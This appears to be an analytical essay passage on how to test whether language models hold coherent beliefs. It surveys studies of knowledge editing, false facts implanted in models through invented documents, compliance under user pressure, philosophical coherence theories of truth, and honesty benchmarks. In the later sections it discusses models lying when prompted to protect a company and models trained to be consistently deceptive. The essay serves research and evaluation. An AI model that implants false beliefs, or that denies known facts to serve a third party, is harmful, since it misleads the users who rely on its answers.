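A process with this property is called a martingale. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6. After the model writes "A", that probability might rise to 0.7, and after it writes anything else, the probability might fall to 0.45. This fits the definition because the weighted average is still $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.6$. If the average were 0.5, the model would be drifting away from A for no reason.

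Llama 3.1 8B's answers drifted for about the first five and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief that it can't access immediately. But on a common-sense test, its accuracy was only 50 per cent when they estimated its belief from long runs of answers, compared with 78 per cent when they asked each question directly. The instruction to write a series of answers may have changed what the model wrote. When they put five of the model's ordinary answers into the prompt first, accuracy returned to 78 per cent, so where the answers settled depended on how the series began.

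A lookup table would pass this test, because its earlier answers would have no effect on its later ones. So drift is evidence of a fault, but a lack of drift doesn't distinguish a coherent representation from a rigid one. To tell them apart, the evaluator also needs a test in which the answer ought to change.

### Whether a change reaches its consequences

Researchers can also change a fact inside a model and see what else changes. Cohen, Biran and colleagues created about 4,000 such edits for *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). If an edit moves the footballer Lionel Messi to a different team, for example, the model should also change its answer about which league he plays in. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should still name his mother and other siblings correctly.

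The study counted only edits that had worked and questions whose original answers the model had known. Methods that alter a model's weights still averaged only 38 to 66 per cent on the related questions. On GPT-2, they succeeded 14 to 39 per cent of the time when a question combined the edited fact with another one.

Only a minority of these failures were cases of an old belief surviving, although they look like the whale with gills. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures in each of three models after edits with ROME, a method that makes a small change to the weights that seem to store a fact. Each model gave its old answer in 20 to 27 per cent of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave another wrong answer. The edits had often damaged related knowledge without replacing it.

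Writing "Imagine that..." and the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the model's weights, by 29 percentage points on average for LLaMA. So the model could often work out the consequences of a fact given in the prompt, even when an edit to its weights failed to produce them. A poor result after an edit may therefore reflect the editing method more than any rigidity in the model.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used a more thorough method. The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by training it on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true. One fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its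 equipment. The false temperature should affect all three answers, although the questions didn't mention it.

The trained models generally used all but the most absurd false facts in such tasks, while models edited with a method similar to ROME mostly did not. This is much better than the earlier results, but it doesn't show that the models worked out every consequence themselves. The researchers based the documents on a description of each fact that included supporting background and possible implications, so the documents may have stated some of the tested consequences. A cleaner test would remove any documents that did so before training.

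The absurd facts provide an example of incomplete revision. One model had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used this false law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The model had added the new claim without losing the old one, which violates the second postulate if both count as beliefs.

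The more plausible beliefs mostly survived four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Making a version of Qwen3 reason for longer didn't reliably weaken them either. In one case, it noted that baking at 350°F is common advice and still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues count this resistance as a sign of genuine belief, but a rigid scheme would produce the same resistance, so it is hard to tell which this was. A person who had read 40,000 documents recommending 450°F might reasonably be unmoved by a debate, but should probably change their mind if their cakes kept burning at that temperature.

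### Redefining relations in the prompt

A prompt can also give familiar words new relations to each other. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words in which each was next to the previous one on the grid, but never described the grid itself. To see whether the model's activations came to reflect it, they calculated

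$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. The sum is small when neighbouring words have similar activations. It fell as the list grew longer, and the activations came to form a grid. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at choosing a valid next word. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" started out close together in an early layer but ended up on opposite sides in a later one.

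The days of the week behaved differently. Llama's activations normally arrange them in a ring from Monday to Sunday. When the researchers put the days in a new order, the old ring remained in the two directions in which the activations varied most, and the new one appeared in the next two. With enough examples, the model still followed the new order. Keeping the old ring isn't a sign of rigidity, because Tuesday still follows Monday outside the puzzle. The model needs both orders, and has to use the one the question is about.

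A model may still be unable to use the new arrangement for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models similar lists, followed by examples of a rule such as "go two steps down the grid". On a grid of 16 words, the models applied the rule to a new word correctly about 40 per cent of the time, well above the 6 per cent or so expected from guessing. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of them scored above 75 per cent, which suggests that the rule was not the main difficulty.

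Lepori and colleagues conclude that the reorganised activations were largely inert, meaning they contained the new structure but the models didn't use it for the new task. The grid was also less clear in the activations for the same words when they appeared in the examples of the rule. Reasoning models from leading companies sometimes succeeded, but not reliably, though newer ones may do better. An evaluator who finds that activations have changed to fit new evidence should also check whether the change affects answers to a different kind of question.

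### Coherent here and plausible elsewhere

A model that applied the most common pattern everywhere would usually give sensible answers. *Operator-Mismatch Contrastive Learning for World-Relative Trajectory Coherence* (Octadion, Sundana and Yudistira, 2026) shows how easily ordinary tests can miss this rigidity. It studies small networks that are shown simulated objects in motion and have to select the continuation that fits best. The rules, such as the strength of gravity, differ between scenes, and the network has to infer them from the motion it has been shown.

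A standard network chose the right continuation more than 99 per cent of the time when the wrong ones were scrambled or impossible. But when the alternative was a realistic continuation from a world with different rules, it chose the right one only about 51 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Octadion and colleagues prove that the first kind of test can't reveal this failure, because it never includes a continuation that would be right under different rules.

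Training with such alternatives raised the second figure to between 67 and 72 per cent, and to 74 per cent on an independent set of scenes. Probes identified the rules in force about equally well before and after this change, so the standard network already had information that it didn't use in its judgments. The same test would work for a language model, although these networks were not language models. An evaluator could describe a town where the shops close on Wednesdays instead of Sundays, then ask when Ada can buy bread. The answer "any day except Sunday" would be wrong here, although it would be plausible in many towns.

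### Revision and mere compliance

A model that changes its answers easily may just be agreeing with whoever spoke last. The first postulate of belief revision doesn't rule this out, because a chatbot that accepts everything a user says satisfies it. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson described what to do with a claim after deciding to accept it. Later theorists, such as Sven Ove Hansson, studied forms of revision that can reject the new claim.

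In Bayesian terms, a user's remark is evidence only to the extent that the user would be more likely to make it if the claim were true. A marine biologist's report that whales produce milk has a high likelihood ratio. "Are you sure?" has a ratio close to 1 if the user says it after every answer, so it should change almost nothing. An evaluator can therefore compare how a model responds to good reasons with how it responds to bare insistence:

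| Test | Rigid scheme | Compliant model | Coherent representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Give strong evidence against the answer | Same answer | New answer | New answer |
| Insist without giving a reason | Same answer | New answer | Same answer |
| After a change, ask about a consequence | No change to test | Often the old answer | New answer |
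| Explain that the evidence was a mistake | Same answer | Whatever the user now suggests | Original answer |

An evaluator can identify the rigid scheme by presenting strong evidence and the compliant model by insisting without evidence. Rewording doesn't separate any of the three cases. Real models will fall somewhere between them, so the evaluator should vary the strength of the evidence and check that stronger evidence produces larger changes.

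Probes alone may not distinguish compliance from belief. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, when a model's instructions included a false fact, an ordinary truth probe classified the fact as true, and the model used it in related tasks. But the model often abandoned the fact when challenged, while models trained on documents containing the fact usually kept it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to treat facts listed in the prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still gave way when a user pushed back over several turns.

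A model can be right to give way in such cases. A single line in a prompt is weaker evidence than thousands of documents, so a belief based on it should be easier to overturn. Whether the model should give way depends on whether the user gave a reason. If it drops the claim about cakes because a user describes a burnt one, it should also change the temperature in its code for the oven. The model is only being agreeable if it drops the claim because the user sounds annoyed and leaves the code as it was.

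## What coherence shows about truthfulness

Suppose a museum used to close at six but now closes at five. It has always stopped admitting visitors half an hour before closing. A chatbot that tells visitors the closing time could have any of these faults:

| What the chatbot represents | What it says | True? | Honest? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes at 6:00, last entry at 5:30 | "Six" | No | Yes | Yes |
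| Closes at 6:00, last entry at 5:30 | "Five", to hurry people along | Yes | No | Yes |
| Closes at 5:00, last entry at 5:30 | "Five" | Yes | Yes | No |

A truthful system says what is true, an honest one says what it believes, and a coherent one has representations that fit together. Each row describes a system with two of these qualities but not the third, so having any two does not guarantee the third.

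The faults also have different consequences. The first chatbot only needs the new timetable. The second is right by luck, and would mislead people if the museum went back to closing at six. The third answers this question correctly but could send someone to the museum at a quarter past five, after it has closed.

### Consistent fictions

According to the coherence theory of truth, a claim is true because it coheres with a certain set of other claims, rather than because it matches the facts. Several British idealists held a theory of this kind around 1900. On the simplest version, that set is whatever the first chatbot believes, so the chatbot would be right that the museum closes at six.

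Bertrand Russell objected in 1907 that false claims can cohere with each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* (1996) gives the example of the false claim that Jane Austen was hanged for murder. That claim could fit with everything else in a carefully plotted novel about her trial and still be false.

The best reply is that truth is coherence with claims people believe, and nobody believes the ones in the novel. In 1989, Ralph Walker asked what makes it true that people believe one set of claims and not the other. If the answer is more coherence, the novel could include the claim that everyone believes it. If the answer is that people just do believe one set, then at least one truth seems to depend on a fact rather than on coherence. Coherentists can accept this fact and still say that the claim about it is true because it coheres with other beliefs.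 This is consistent, but it is hard to see why being believed should matter to truth unless beliefs tend to match the facts.

The reply also doesn't help evaluators judge the chatbot, because the chatbot may really believe that the museum closes at six. Coherence with what people believe would be a better standard, but evaluators would then have to compare the chatbot's beliefs with something outside the chatbot.

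Theories on which coherence justifies beliefs but doesn't make them true face a similar problem, called the isolation objection. A set of beliefs could fit together perfectly without any contact with the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as beliefs about what one seems to see or remember. Coherence then only has to add to the credibility that some beliefs already have, which it can do under the right conditions.

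### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and a model answers it twice. Each answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the nine wrong options. If the errors are independent, the probability that both answers are right is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. The probability that both give the same wrong answer is $9 \times (0.3/9)^2 = 0.01$. So if the two answers agree, the probability that they are right is

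$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.01} = 0.98.$$

But if the model always makes the same mistake twice, its answers agree every time, and the probability that they are right is still 0.7. Other assumptions give other results:

| How the two answers are related | Chance of being right if they agree |
|---|---|
| Independent, errors spread over nine options | 98% |
| Independent, but every error falls on the same option | 84% |
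| Second answer copies the first half the time, otherwise independent | 79% |
| Second answer always copies the first | 70% |
| Independent guesses, each right 10% of the time | 10% |

The second row describes a popular misconception. Two independent answers can easily agree on a mistake if only one mistake is tempting.

C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it very probable, provided that each has at least a little credibility alone. Laurence BonJour thought that independence was enough. The last row supports Lewis, because agreement between two guesses does not change the probability that the answer is right. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson later proved this more generally, although Huemer has since questioned whether the proof uses the right definition of independence. If the answers were worse than guesses, agreement would make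 them less likely to be right. For example, if each answer were right only 5 per cent of the time, an agreed answer would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

A language model's answers are rarely independent. Suppose many websites have copied an article that gives the wrong year for a battle. A model trained on them may give that year however someone words the question, and it may give related answers that fit the mistake, such as the wrong age for the general. Another company's model may agree because it learned from the same websites. These answers all come from one article, so their agreement doesn't make the year more likely to be right. *The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson, 2005) makes the same point about witnesses who "have fudged their story into agreement".

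Repeating or rewording a question can't remove an error that the model learned from its training data. Asking a model trained on different text would be better, but most large models learn from much of the same public writing.

### Why no measure of coherence tracks truth

*An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006) shows that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is more likely to be true, all else being equal. This holds even when the sources are independent and individually credible.

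They compare two sets of three claims, where a separate source reports each claim. These are the probabilities, before anyone hears the reports, that a given number of the claims are false:

| Number of false claims | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Two | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Three | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Let $x$ be the probability that a source reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. A low $x$ means that the source is reliable. If $a_i$ is the probability that exactly $i$ claims are false, the probability that all three are true, given the reports, is

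$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3}.$$

When $x = 0.1$, this is 0.61 for set A and 0.65 for set B. When $x = 0.5$, it is 0.17 for set A and 0.15 for set B, so set A is now higher. Reliable sources seldom make two mistakes at once, so the main danger is that only one claim is false, which is more likely in set A. With less reliable sources, it is a serious possibility that both claims are false, which is much more likely in set B.

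A measure of coherence depends only on how probable the claims are, separately and in combination, so its ranking of the two sets stays the same when the sources become less reliable. The set it ranks higher will therefore be less likely to be true than the other at one of the two levels of reliability. For example, the overlap measure, which divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is, gives 0.11 for set A and 0.05 for set B, so it ranks A higher even though B is more likely to be true when the sources are reliable.

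Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption in their argument is that any two sets of claims can be ranked by coherence. They also show that the problem disappears for existing measures when each set has only two claims and both sets start out equally probable.

Olsson reached a similar conclusion from an even simpler case, in which two witnesses make the same claim. Each is completely reliable with probability $r$, and otherwise makes the claim at random, with a probability equal to the claim's own initial probability, $h$. Once both have made the claim, its probability is

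$$\frac{(h + r(1-h))^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}.$$

When two witnesses name the same suspect, the probability that they are right depends on the number of equally likely suspects and on $r$, the probability that each witness is reliable. If $r = 0.5$, they are right with probability 0.99 when there are a hundred suspects and only 0.90 when there are two, because two random witnesses would hardly ever pick the same person out of a hundred. If $r = 0.05$, the probabilities are 0.28 with a hundred suspects and 0.55 with two, because reliable witnesses are so rare that the low starting probability of each suspect's guilt matters more. Shogenji's measure, which favours agreement on something specific, gives the agreement a score of 100 with a hundred suspects and 2 with two, so it ranks the two cases correctly when $r = 0.5$ but not when $r = 0.05$.

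The overlap measure avoids this counterexample by giving both agreements a score of 1. But equal scores don't show which agreement is more likely to be true, and the measure still fails in the case with three claims.

These results rule out a guarantee, but coherence may still be a useful guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the well-known measures of coherence, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases. Incoherence is also informative, whether or not the sources are independent, because contradictory claims can't all be true. An evaluator who wants to use a model's consistency as a sign that it is right should therefore test how well consistency predicts correctness on similar questions with known answers.

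### Consistency as a signal

Researchers first used consistency mainly to find mistakes. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed it as a test for models that outperform people, because people may be unable to check those models' answers. They found that a chess engine gave very different evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 also forecast that some sporting records would get worse and then better, although a record can't get worse. Using consistency to identify correct answers is more ambitious, because it relies on the model's errors being unstable.

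Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, test this by adding an irrelevant sentence on the same topic to the start of a question. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sample 30 answers with such additions and 30 without, then measure how far the two sets of answers differ. If $P$ is the distribution of answers to the original question and $P'$ is the distribution with the added sentences, the score is

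$$1 - D(P, P'),$$

where $D$ is a distance between 0 and 1. Calculating the score doesn't require the right answer.

They tested 16 models on six sets of questions. The table gives the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, averaged over the models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It compares their score with repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree.

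| Questions | Repeating the question | Changing the context |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Long factual answers | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Computer code | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Common sense | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 |

Changing the context worked better than repeating the question on every set, but usually only slightly. Its advantage was clearer when Wu and colleagues compared the scores with the proportion of answers that were right. On the short factual questions, the average gap was 0.166 for changing the context and 0.393 for repeating the question. Many models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to these questions, but adding an irrelevant sentence often changed it.

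Many of the statistics questions fell into a group that Wu and colleagues call "biased", where the models did poorly but their answers hardly changed with the context. The method fails on these questions because, as the researchers acknowledge, "a model can be consistent and still wrong". They suggest that the models may have learned common misconceptions in training, which would make their errors dependent. They haven't tested this explanation, but it would account for why consistency is such a poor signal here.

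Some of the "biased" questions may instead reflect stable uncertainty. The score compares two distributions, so a model that answers "1912" half the time and "1915" half the time would score close to 1 if the added sentences didn't change those proportions. An evaluator should therefore also check how often the answers agree within each set.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, examine a model's knowledge of related facts as well as its answer. On 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 samples, its accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent when they added misleading context. For example, it always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when simulated peers favoured him.

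Xu and colleagues expected a belief to be more robust if the model also knew the facts around it, such as other details of Viana's career. If $p^*$ is the share of samples in which the model answers the main question correctly, and $p_1, \dots, p_m$ are the shares for $m$ related questions, their score is

$$p^* \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_m)^{1/m}.$$

If the model always answers the main question and one related question correctly, and answers a second related question correctly 25 per cent of the time, the score is $\sqrt{1 \times 0.25} = 0.5$. In the experiments, each main question had about eight related ones.

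They then took the questions the model had consistently answered correctly and compared those with high and low scores. Under pressure from simulated peers, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 per cent on the highest-scoring 35 per cent of questions and by 28.8 per cent on the lowest-scoring 35 per cent. The other three models showed similar differences. These drops are much smaller than the one in the first experiment, so how fragile a model's answers seem depends a lot on how researchers pressure it.

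This is good evidence that right answers are more stable when the model knows related facts, but it isn't evidence that coherent answers are more likely to be right, because all the answers compared were initially right. The score also depends on an answer key, so a model with a detailed, perfectly consistent but false picture of Viana's career would score close to zero. Perhaps the model knows some subjects better than others, and this explains both the correct related answers and the resistance to pressure.

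Xu and colleagues also taught a model 100 facts it had previously got wrong, and trained it to give the same answers whatever text came before the question. The model was then right 60.6 per cent of the time under pressure, compared with 33.4 per cent for the better of two ordinary training methods. However, greater consistency makes a model more truthful only if the consistent answers are right, and Xu and colleagues warn that people could use the same method to protect false beliefs from correction.

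### Whether a false answer is a lie

Whether Qwen3 lied when it switched from Viana to Palis depends on whether it believed its new answer. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Many went along with the group at least once. Some said afterwards that they had known the answer was wrong, while others had come to doubt their own judgment. Only the first group were dishonest, although both gave the same answer.

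Some evidence suggests that the right answers were still available to the models. When Xu and colleagues prompted Qwen3 to reconsider, the drop in accuracy on its low-scoring questions shrank from 28.8 to 16.0 per cent. But someone who has honestly changed their mind can also change it back. A better test would be to ask the model about a consequence of the answer, such as who represented Brazil at a meeting of the union's officers that year. If the model answered "Palis" to the original question but relied on Viana for this one, it would look more like Asch's first group.

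A lie requires the speaker to believe that what they are saying is false, so an evaluator has to establish what the model believes, not just whether its answer is true, before calling the answer a lie. Suppose a manufacturer has recalled a kettle. An evaluator asks a model 20 times, in several neutral wordings, whether there has been a recall. The evaluator then tells the model to protect the manufacturer's reputation and asks 20 more times.

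| "Yes" to neutral questions | "Yes" under pressure | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | The model is probably denying something it believes |
| 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Pressure changes its answer, but it had no settled belief to deny |
| 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Its answer is false but may be honest |

In the second case, the evaluator can still say that the answer is false, that it depends on who is asking and why, and that the model sometimes answers correctly. The model may also be dishonest about how sure it is. If it claims that there has "certainly" been no recall, it expresses more confidence than its other answers support, which is a different fault from lying about the recall.

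Honesty tests use much the same design. For the MASK benchmark, released in 2025, Richard Ren and colleagues asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then compared the answers with what the models said when a prompt gave them a reason to lie. If a model's neutral answers conflicted, the researchers treated it as having no belief and didn't count its response as a lie. This separates honesty from accuracy, because a model with a false belief still counts as honest if it states that belief under pressure. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

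The design treats consistency as evidence of belief, which is more reasonable than treating it as evidence of truth. Consistent answers are poor evidence of truth when they repeat an error from the same training data, but a wrong answer that a model learned from a popular website and gives every time may still be what it believes. The neutral answers don't have to be independent reports about the world, as long as they all come from one believer. We can't assume that they do, because the neutral and pressured questions are usually asked in separate conversations.

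A prompt that applies pressure can also change what a model believes. If the manufacturer's instructions include a report denying the recall, the model may reasonably find it convincing. The evaluator should give the model the same report in a neutral conversation and see whether its answer changes. If it does, the report may have persuaded the model, and only a further change under pressure would suggest dishonesty.

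A model's answers to neutral questions could also be stable because it is consistently deceptive. If developers trained it never to admit to the recall, it would deny the recall in both conditions and appear honest. Its decisions could help to expose this. Smolin and Wilder compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions, and an honesty test could similarly ask the model which kettles a shop should take off its shelves, without mentioning a recall. If the model reliably picked out the recalled kettle from others that were otherwise just as safe, it would be using information that it denied having.

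Reading the model's activations could provide further evidence. But some truth probes have failed badly on negated sentences, so a probe that marks the recall as "true" doesn't by itself show that the model believes the recall is real. If the probe, the neutral answers and the decisions all indicate that it does, the evaluator has a strong case that the model is lying when it denies the recall. If they conflict, the evaluator should report which changed and under what conditions, and leave open whether the model lied.
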